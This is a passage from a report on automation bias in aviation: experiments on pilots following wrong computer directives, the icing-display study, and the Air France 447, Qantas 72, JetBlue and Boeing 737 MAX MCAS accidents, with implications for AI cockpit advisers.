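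Surprisingly, having a partner did not help. Students caught about 46 per cent of the wrong directives across the whole study. If each member of a pair had caught that share independently and spoken up, the pair would have caught 71 per cent. The partners may have overlooked the same things, or each may have left the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. The multiplication problems probably distracted them as well.

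In a parallel experiment published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional two-person crews. These crews also received the false fire message and tended to remember signs of fire that had not appeared. Two crews left the engine running. They had the same authority as the crews that shut it down but, unlike those crews, they knew that no other indicator had confirmed the message.

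This experiment had no pilots working alone, so it cannot show how much a second professional helps. The unreliable-airspeed experiment by Etherington and colleagues compared one pilot with two, and the results favoured two. Skitka's result is weak support for proposals to fly with one pilot, because airline pilots train to monitor each other and her students had not.

The pilots' associations put more hope in transparency. In 2015, Dorneich and colleagues tested one form of transparency, an aid that gave pilots reasons for its recommendations. According to Mosier and colleagues' summary, the reasons affected how much pilots trusted the aid but did not improve their decisions. When the aid's information was good, pilots trusted it with or without reasons. When the information was poor, they trusted it more if it gave reasons, whereas calibrated trust would require them to trust it less.

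The same experiment provides some evidence on stress. Under high workload, airline pilots tended to choose the aid's top plan even though it lacked important information and was not the best one. This suggests that pilots check advice less when a failure leaves them busiest, although high workload is milder than fear and no simulator study can fully reproduce an emergency.

### Why people follow a wrong directive

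To test whether people fail to look at contradictory evidence or see it and discount it, Skitka gave participants the evidence directly. Seventy students read about a bang, smoke and difficult handling on an airliner. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how often each source was right, for example 50 per cent of the time for the computer and 80 per cent for the gauges, and they chose which engine to shut down. They made 18 such choices, in which the reliabilities and the distance to the nearest airport varied.

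Most of the time, the students followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01, so as a group they had no bias. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people act on the computer's message before looking elsewhere.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Written percentages make two sources easy to compare, but cockpit instruments do not come with them, so people who weigh evidence sensibly on paper may still weigh it badly while flying.

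In two further scenarios, students showed a different bias, tending to follow whichever source indicated that action was needed. In one, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might have an engine problem, and in the other, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Either the computer or the gauges indicated a problem that required action, while the other indicated that all was well. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed, and 0.38 towards the gauges when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous neighbourhood.

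The false engine-fire message also called for action, while the other instruments showed nothing unusual. Some of the pilots' compliance may therefore reflect a preference for acting on a possible danger rather than deference to a computer. If so, pilots are more likely to follow a display that calls for action than a gauge in its normal range, regardless of which is right.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments in Berlin in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could verify a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record which evidence each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

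In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed, which supports Skitka's explanation, but a minority had opened them all. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in three ways: people check too little, they see the contradiction and discount it, or they look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. An earlier measurement supports the third, since participants who avoided the error had spent more time on the readings than those who made it.

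Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that omission and commission errors both come from how people allocate attention. On this account, a person with several tasks shifts attention from automation that has worked well to something else. In other experiments, which fit this account, people monitored automation less well when they had several tasks and the automation was consistently reliable than when monitoring was their only task or the reliability varied. Moving the monitored display nearer to the centre of view did not remove the errors, so where people look does not fully explain them.

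Mosier and Skitka's older account gives a larger role to decisions, such as leaving a job to the automation. The two accounts overlap, because deciding to rely on an aid also determines where attention goes. The phantom memories suggest that airlines would need both easier checks and better training, since pilots who believe they have already checked will see no reason to look again.

Some inattention is also rational. Moray and colleagues argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but point out that it would mean almost no monitoring of very reliable aircraft automation. A pilot could reasonably follow this rule for a whole career and still be unprepared for a serious failure.

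Seeing an automated aid fail helps to counter overreliance on it. In the Berlin studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks, and a failure changed behaviour more than a period of reliable service did. Airlines could therefore plant faulty recommendations in simulator training, though too many might teach crews to reject good advice.

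### False alarms, misses and the aid's history

How people respond to an aid also depends on the kind of mistakes it has made before. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the aid gives an alert, from reliance, which means carrying on when it gives none. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

In the 2000s, Dixon and Wickens tested people who operated simulated drones with an imperfect aid for detecting system failures. When the aid gave many false alarms, participants began to ignore its alarms and missed real failures. When it failed to report many failures, they watched the raw gauges more closely and neglected their other tasks. They also responded faster to the alarms it did give, which suggests that they did not verify them.

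*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. False alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, and misses reduced reliance more than false alarms did. Participants trusted an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time less than a perfect one, whichever type of error it tended to make. Trust helped to explain the effect of errors on compliance, but not on reliance. Pilots' stated trust in an aid may therefore reveal little about whether they keep watching while it is silent.

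This pattern helps explain the engine-fire result. A pilot who has rarely or never had a false fire warning has good reason to treat the next one as real. The drawback of designing warnings that are almost never false is that crews become less prepared to doubt them. In the error model, false alarms tend to raise both *d* and *f*, so designers cannot fix the problem by making an aid less reliable, as people would reject more of the correct alerts along with more of the faulty ones.

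How participants interpret an alarm also matters. Lees and Lee found in 2007 that false alarms lowered trust and compliance, but that both rose when people considered an alarm unnecessary because the automation had rated a situation as more hazardous than they did. A crew that understands why a cautious system gave an alert may therefore keep obeying it, even after many alerts that led to nothing.

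Most of these findings concern how people divide their attention and should also apply to AI aids, whose developers must likewise balance false alarms against misses. The rates at which people caught errors should not be assumed to hold, because the students in Skitka's and the Berlin studies could usually check the aid against other readings within seconds, while a pilot with an AI adviser may need several minutes to work out an answer independently.

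*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same concept to AI and links over-reliance to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. More direct experimental evidence comes from medicine. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with a decision-support system, and its wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy at every level of experience, even though they had the images in front of them.

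## Wrong guidance in an emergency: the icing experiment and Air France 447

Bad advice about ice can be more dangerous than a false engine-fire message. A pilot who obeys the false fire message loses one engine, and the aircraft can usually fly without it. But ice on the wings and ice on the tail require opposite responses, so a pilot who follows the wrong instruction may make a stall worse, perhaps a few hundred feet above the ground.

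### Why the two kinds of icing need opposite responses

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too large. The air stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice changes the shape of the wing's front edge, so the wing stalls at a smaller angle than the pilot expects. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power.

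The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, usually pushes downwards, which keeps the nose from dropping. If ice makes the tailplane stall, that push weakens and the nose falls. The remedy, according to AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls*, is to raise the nose, retract the flaps and reduce power. Pilots learn to recover from a wing stall, but generally not from a tailplane stall.

Before a Colgan Air Dash 8 crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the captain pulled the nose up and the first officer retracted the flaps. AVweb reports that some commentators believe the crew had recently trained for tail stalls and mistook a wing stall for one. The official investigation did not adopt this explanation, but both actions match the tail-stall procedure.

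Pilots have few ways to tell where the ice is. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey in which 93 per cent of regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for it. Only 386 of the 6,407 pilots who received the survey answered, so the exact percentage means little. Pilots cannot always see the tail, particularly at night, and they have to suspect ice before they look. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) lists a weaker response from the elevator, the control surface on the tailplane, among the signs of tail icing, but adds that a pilot may not notice it while the autopilot is flying. An aid that located the ice would therefore be useful, but its advice would be hard to check.

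### The icing experiment

Nadine Sarter, who later led the FAA study that included Qantas 32, tested such an aid with her colleague Schroeder in an experiment published in 2001. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that gave instructions for responding.

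Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that moved and reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as a shaking airframe or shaking controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

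Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both left pilots worse off than those who had no aid. Bragg and colleagues give the share of stalls, with the two displays combined:

| Condition | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30 per cent |
| Aid, accurate information | 18 per cent |
| Aid, inaccurate information | 89 per cent |

Accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, while inaccurate information raised it by 59. Sarter and Schroeder found that the harm from inaccurate information was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

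A plausible reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the reported ice location does not fit the way the aircraft is shaking. A command display removes this step. Familiarity probably matters for a similar reason, since a pilot who has never felt a tailplane stall has nothing to compare the advice with.

The stall rates do not directly measure whether pilots followed the aid's advice. Some may have stalled because they doubted the aid and lost time deciding. The groups were also small, and Bragg and colleagues do not state how many approaches each percentage is based on. Still, a rise from 30 to 89 per cent is too large to dismiss as a quirk of nine or eighteen pilots.

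### How reliable the aid would have to be

The error model at the start of this report compared an aid that a pilot checks with an aid acting alone. The icing experiment allows a different comparison, between a pilot with an aid and a pilot without one. If the aid is inaccurate with probability *p*, the expected stall rate with it is

18.08(1 − *p*) + 88.89*p*,

in per cent. At the experiment's 70 per cent reliability, *p* is 0.3 and the result is about 39 per cent, clearly worse than the 30 per cent for pilots who had no aid. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.17. On these figures, an aid has to be right about 83 per cent of the time before pilots are safer with it than without it. Each inaccurate message cancels the benefit of about five accurate ones.

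The calculation assumes that the two stall rates stay the same as the aid improves, which is doubtful. Pilots might check a better aid less, which would raise the 89 per cent, or act faster on its good advice, which would lower the 18 per cent. A command display on its own would probably need to be more than 83 per cent reliable, because its errors do more harm, but the combined figures are not enough to work out how much more.

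The aid in the experiment stood in for a system that Bragg and colleagues were developing, in which a neural network would estimate the severity of icing from changes in how the aircraft flew. In computer simulations of a version with limited inputs, the estimate was wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time by more than a tenth of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one.

Icing could be harder to identify in real weather. Bragg and colleagues found that some long atmospheric waves cause a loss of performance that resembles icing, and they expected to need more research to tell the two apart. In the experiment with pilots, the researchers chose when the aid would be wrong instead of using the network's own mistakes, so the results do not show how often a learned system would give wrong advice.

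### Status or command

The two accounts of the experiment differ in their recommendations, although Sarter was an author of both. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In the later paper, Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command display, even one that is sometimes wrong, may be better when the pilot must respond at once, for instance to a stall. They preferred a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

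An icing stall on approach is urgent, and a wrong response can kill everyone on board. The second rule therefore recommends both displays for the situation the experiment tested. The first rule is clearer but too strict, because an imperfect command display could still prevent more stalls than it causes. The choice depends on how often the aid is wrong in that emergency, which designers may not know in advance.

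Bragg and colleagues' cockpit design also included a continuously updated indication of the aid's reliability, similar to the confidence figures that the pilots' associations want from AI. The designers still listed overreliance as a problem for future research, so they did not regard the indication as a complete solution.

### Did time pressure cause the errors?

The icing experiment put pilots under time pressure but did not isolate its effect. To do that, the researchers would have had to give some pilots the same wrong advice with plenty of time to examine it. They varied when the ice appeared, which may have changed the time available, but their published summary reports no effect of timing.

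The experiment therefore supports the claim that pilots can be badly misled in an urgent situation, but it does not establish that urgency made them vulnerable. Stress may increase deference, but Skitka's students, who faced no emergency, also followed most of the wrong directives.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died. The main account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigators.

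The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots at the controls. The one flying had 2,936 flight hours and the other had 6,547. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his relief, responsible for operational decisions.

By 02:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the flight envelope protection that normally prevents a stall.

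The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. The procedure gives suitable values for pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and thrust to use until the readings return.

Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague saw the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about six degrees, but the aircraft kept climbing. The colleague apparently thought the correction was under way and returned to diagnosing the fault.

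These pilots were legally free to act, the controls responded to their inputs, and no software stopped them from lowering the nose. The pilot in command returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. His final authority was of little use by then, because he had to work out what had happened from confusing instruments and two colleagues who did not understand it either.

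### What the flight director commanded

The flight director displays commands as green bars in the centre of the pilot's main screen. The pilot follows them by moving the controls until the aircraft symbol lines up with the bars. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the bars disappeared, but the flight director stayed switched on, so the bars returned by themselves whenever its inputs seemed valid again. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button.

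The BEA worked out when the bars were visible after the autopilot disconnected and which vertical target they were following:

| Bars visible (UTC) | Vertical target | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:17–02:10:21 | Capture cruise altitude | The pilot has already pulled the nose up |
| 02:10:26–02:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 ft/min | The other pilot asks him to descend |
| 02:10:42–02:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | The left-hand speed reading is valid again |
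| 02:10:47–02:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | Continuous stall warning starts at 02:10:51 |
| 02:12:52–02:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 ft/min | The aircraft is falling in a full stall |

They also appeared for about a second near the end of the flight, in a mode that the recorder did not capture.

The target of 6,000 feet per minute was about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. The flight director thus seems to have set its target from the climb that the pilot's error had produced, so its guidance was not an independent check on him.

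The bars sometimes showed a nose-down order even when the target was a climb. When they returned at 02:10:26, the pilot had pitched up so far that they first showed an order to lower the nose, and his inputs agreed with it. The order then changed to nose-up while his colleague was asking for a descent. When the continuous stall warning started, the bars were showing an order for slightly more nose-up pitch, the opposite of what the aircraft needed.

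The flight director bars cannot be the reason the climb began. They disappeared three seconds after the autopilot disconnected and stayed off for nine seconds. By the time they returned, the pilot had already raised the nose sharply enough to set off a brief stall warning. The BEA suggests several reasons why he first pulled back on the stick, including surprise, a false drop of about 300 feet on his altitude display and his earlier wish to climb above the cloud. The bars were also not visible when he held the stick back for about 30 seconds after the captain's return.

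Their influence is more plausible in the minute between those two periods. For most of that minute, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. The investigators thought the pilot was probably trying to follow the bar, perhaps because he thought it would keep him at cruising level. The bar may also have indicated a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which pilots memorise for a stall warning just after take-off. If he remembered this figure, the bad advice would have seemed to confirm it.

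The strength of the claim varies within the report. In the analysis, the BEA considers it likely that the flight director had an influence. In the list of causes, it says only that the bars may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. In the recommendations, it says it is "not sure that the crew followed the orders from the flight director", or even that they noticed the bars appearing and disappearing. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), is therefore much too strong.

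The recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the investigators recalculated the commands shown by the bars from other data, with good accuracy for some periods and less for others. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an AI system showed the pilot, and this accident supports that demand. Recalculating the output of a learned system would require the exact version of the model and all its inputs.

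The accident also shows a weakness in the associations' hope for transparency. A line at the top of the pilots' screens displayed the flight director's current mode and would have shown that it was directing them to climb. Neither pilot called out the mode changes. The explanation for the advice was available, but reading and interpreting it took attention that the crew was using elsewhere.

### The correct warning that the crew did not act on

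The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", and neither pilot mentioned it. The green bars were visible for almost all of that time. Every time the warning sounded during the flight, the angle of attack was above the warning threshold.

This was a wrong override only if the pilot flying took in the warning and rejected it, and the recordings don't show whether he did. He applied full thrust when the continuous warning began, which suggests he may have heard it, since pilots had learned to apply full thrust as part of the response at low altitude. But he kept pulling the nose up, and about 50 seconds later he said he had the impression of going fast, and he reduced thrust to idle.

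He had some reasons to fear excessive speed. One of the first fault messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The shaking that comes with a stall could also have misled him. On the A330 it occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' training had associated it with flying too fast as well as too slowly. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is roughly true in normal law but not in alternate law.

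The design of the stall warning then made recovery harder, because the warning became a misleading guide to whether the pilot's actions were working. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded to the restarted warning by pulling up, after which it stopped.

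Other crews had also doubted the stall warning. The BEA compared seventeen events in which crews lost airspeed data in similar conditions. The crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. Those warnings were usually brief, and doing little about them proved safe if the crew kept pitch and thrust steady. This pattern makes the Air France 447 crew's distrust a firmer finding than the influence of the flight director bars.

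The contrast between the bars and the warning resembles the one in the icing experiment. The bars showed the pilot what to do, while the warning indicated a condition and he had to remember the remedy. But the bars were also green and in the center of his display, whereas the warning was only a sound, because the computers could not calculate the position of the red-and-black strip that normally accompanies it on the speed scale. We therefore cannot separate the effect of a command from the effect of a clear visual display on the basis of this one accident.

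### What stress does to attention

In this accident, the same pilot may have accepted faulty advice from one system while he ignored correct advice from another, and he followed only part of his colleague's request to descend. This does not fit well with the idea that stress simply makes a pilot more obedient. Stress can make a pilot both accept more faulty advice and reject more good advice. Which advice he follows then depends largely on which signal is easiest to take in and which agrees with what he already believes.

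Experiments support part of this account. The BEA cites work by Colavita (1974) and others showing that when sight and hearing compete, people tend to favour what they see and can miss the sound. Scannella (2011) measured electrical activity in the brain during a piloting task. According to the BEA, the results seem to confirm that under a heavy workload, such conflicts make people select visual information and disregard critical sounds.

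Flying an airliner on instruments is mostly a visual task, so pilots are less likely to heed a spoken warning that contradicts their displays. Other noise made this worse on Air France 447, where an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. Research indicates that people may ignore alarms that are rare, unreliable or aggressive, and the crew had already heard brief stall warnings after which nothing seemed to happen.

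Checking an instruction uses mental capacity that a pilot also needs for flying and diagnosis. The BEA explains that people respond to their picture of a situation, and that correcting a wrong picture is slow and demanding. A pilot who is struggling to keep the wings level, as this one was, has little capacity left to do this. Strong emotion also makes it harder to recall knowledge, so people fall back on simple rules, and following the flight director bars is one of the simplest in instrument flying.

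These experiments, like Dorneich and colleagues' test of busy airline pilots, mostly concern workload and competing signals, and none put people in fear of their lives. To judge the effect of fear, the investigators relied on the pilots' voices, words and control movements, and they had no recording of the same crew handling the same fault calmly. It is reasonable to infer from this evidence that fear narrowed the crew's attention, but the accident alone cannot prove it.

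Practice could make some of the checking automatic, but only if it resembled the emergency. The pilot flying had trained for unreliable airspeed four months earlier, but the exercise was set shortly after take-off, the crew knew the scenario, and no alarms sounded. Neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The BEA recommended that simulator sessions include surprise.

It also recommended changes that do not rely on the pilot's judgement. It asked EASA to consider requiring pilots to switch the flight director back on manually after the bars disappear. It said the bars should either disappear or give suitable orders when the stall warning sounds. It also said the stall warning should have a dedicated visual signal where needed, and that regulators should review how the warning behaves at very low measured speeds. The crew already had the right to ignore the bars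 and a procedure for switching them off, but these changes would remove the bad advice when a crew is least able to question it.

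## Automation that acts on its own: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The bad guidance on Air France 447 had no effect unless a pilot followed it. Other software moves the control surfaces itself, so the pilot's final authority depends on being able to stop the software or undo what it has done. In 2008, the captain of a Qantas A330 could do neither for about two seconds. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had minutes to respond and a pair of switches that could disconnect the software.

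### Qantas 72: from a false reading to a dive

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. An A330 has three identical units that measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to one of these units, which began sending brief false values. Its processor was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another. The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees, but the unit repeatedly output a value of 50.6.

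The flight control computers receive the readings from all three units and check them against each other. The ATSB sets out the rules, which in simplified form are:

1. The computers normally use the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings.
2. If either of these strays too far from the middle value of the three, the computers use the last good figure for the next 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays wrong for more than one second, they reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
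4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they take the current average once without comparing the readings.

These rules filtered out most of the false values, but not a pair of spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike was too short to trigger rejection, and the second was present when the computers were not comparing values. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26, when the normal range in flight is 1 to 10.

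Two protective functions responded to the supposed stall. One moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and the other, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6. The total of 10 degrees was two-thirds of the elevators' full nose-down travel.

The captain was flying by hand because the autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier. He had seen his airspeed and altitude readings fluctuate while stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. He compared the displays, concluded his own was unreliable, and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. He had caught the bad data, as the pilots' associations would hope, but his choice of display did not affect the data the flight control computers used.

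When the nose dropped, he pulled back on his sidestick almost at once. Airbus's simulations indicate that this did not affect the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds, because the protective functions stayed active until the false value had faded. The aircraft then responded normally, and he recovered after losing 690 feet. By then the sudden drop had thrown almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously, but nobody died.

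A second pitch-down followed two minutes and 41 seconds after the first, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The second pitch-down was milder, partly because repeated computer faults switched the aircraft to alternate law, the backup mode that Air France 447 had also entered. The switch removed one of the two protective functions.

The crew could probably have prevented the second pitch-down by switching off the faulty unit's air data with a button on the overhead panel. However, the early fault messages concerned the unit's other half, which measures position and motion, and the light for an air data fault would not have come on. The ECAM procedures the pilots followed did not include pressing that button. Later they called Qantas's maintenance centre by satellite phone. Staff there noticed that the messages all involved the faulty unit, but suggested switching off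 one of the flight control computers, which did not stop the warnings.

After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault and rewrote the rules for processing angle of attack. But the original software had met the certification standard. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. That is a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours, and the standard allowed up to ten for a failure of this severity. The ATSB thought a worse outcome was very unlikely because the software restricted both functions close to the ground.

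### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

On 30 October 2025, the automation on a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched the aircraft down while it was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). According to a short entry by the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the upset lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the pitch.

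JetBlue identified one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as faulty and replaced it. Airbus then found a possible problem in the design of the ELAC software, so other aircraft might be affected. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA and the FAA made the action mandatory the same day. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that operators had to replace software version L104 with version L103+. News reports said about 6,000 aircraft were affected.

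The cause is still in dispute. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the ELAC's manufacturer, Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators mention a switchover between ELACs but not radiation. The argument is weak because the French entry is two sentences of preliminary data, and corrupted data could itself have led to a switchover. The NTSB lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor and has not yet determined a probable cause.

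The fix did not depend on pilots. A crew would struggle to diagnose a fault that lasts five seconds, and no procedure could have protected the passengers from the first jolt.

### MCAS and Lion Air 610

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX are bigger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affects how the aircraft handles. To compensate, Boeing added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the whole horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The pilot's control column moves only the elevators at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, a pilot pulling with full strength may be unable to hold the nose up.

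MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS to operate even while the pilot was pulling back.

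Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had replaced the day before, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. The crew also received messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

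Once the flaps were fully retracted, the automatic trim pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from operating, but nothing suggests that the pilots knew this. Less than three minutes later the flaps went back up, and MCAS started again. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flap change.

Over the next five minutes and 20 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. The captain mostly held the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer answered air traffic control and looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He had trouble finding it, and it did not deal with the trim problem. Neither the aircraft's manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

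The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's account records no warning to him about the repeated trimming. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, beginning with the next MCAS activation, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force, or about 42 kilograms. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was OK. The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

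Both pilots had more than 5,000 flying hours, although an instructor had noted in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand. A more skilful pilot might have trimmed for longer, as the captain had. But constant correction was a poor form of control because it worked only until someone stopped or did it less well. The captain's corrections may also have hidden the problem by keeping the aircraft roughly level.

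The crew did not use the two stabiliser trim cutout switches between the pilots, which would have stopped MCAS for good. These switches disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, so the pilots then have to move it by hand with a wheel. The switches were part of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, meaning one that keeps moving without a pilot's command, and Boeing expected crews to recognise an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped and started, and the trim wheels of a 737 also turn by themselves in normal flight.

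Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. According to AirlineRatings, KNKT found that Boeing had not tested the largest movement MCAS could command, 2.5 degrees of stabiliser, in a simulator, and had not examined repeated false activations. Boeing had therefore treated the pilot's override as a safeguard without testing it against the kind of failure that occurred. Molloy's summary of the investigation, *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), lists nine contributing factors, so the software was not the only cause, but it names Boeing as the catalyst.

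### Two crews that used the cutout switches

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor. That crew also had a shaking column and instruments that disagreed, and the nose kept trimming down after the flaps came up. The captain moved the switches to cutout. When he turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned, so he switched the trim off again, and the first officer flew the rest of the way using the trim wheel.

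These pilots knew no more about MCAS than the crew that died the next morning, but The Independent reported that a third pilot on the flight deck helped them resolve the problem. Like the extra pilots on Qantas 32, he was free to watch and think while the others flew. KNKT's account suggests that the two crews also divided the work differently. On the earlier flight, the captain gave the first officer control soon after take-off and could concentrate on the fault, while on Lion Air 610 the captain kept flying until the last minute or so.

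The override saved this flight but did not protect the next one, Lion Air 610. In the maintenance log, the crew wrote that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control column's artificial feel had come on. They did not mention the shaking column or, most importantly, their use of the cutout switches. Engineers flushed the left-hand air pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. The voice recording from Lion Air 610 contains no discussion of the logged problems.

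Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA had already warned pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and had told crews to use the cutout switches.

The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the crew used the cutout switches to stop MCAS. A false reading from the left sensor set off the captain's stall warning shortly after take-off. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down twice, and the captain only partly reversed this. The first officer then called for the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the next MCAS command had no effect.

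However, the switches only stopped further movement. The stabiliser was still too far nose-down, and both pilots had to pull hard. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed. At that speed the air pressing on the tail can make the trim wheel very hard to turn, and the first officer said that manual trim was not working. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on, since the flight recorder shows two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed down again, and the aircraft dived.

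American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian final report gave too little weight to the crew's performance, including its failure to reduce thrust. The objection has some merit, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. The warning issued after the Lion Air accident had also noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before switching it off. But the override therefore worked only if the pilots took several steps in the right order, while the control column was shaking and the aircraft was close to the ground.

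The NTSB, quoted by CSET, concluded that the pilots' responses in the two accidents and on the earlier Lion Air flight "differed and did not match the assumptions" behind Boeing's hazard classification. Even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing expected, because they needed several activations to work out what to do.

### How Boeing limited MCAS

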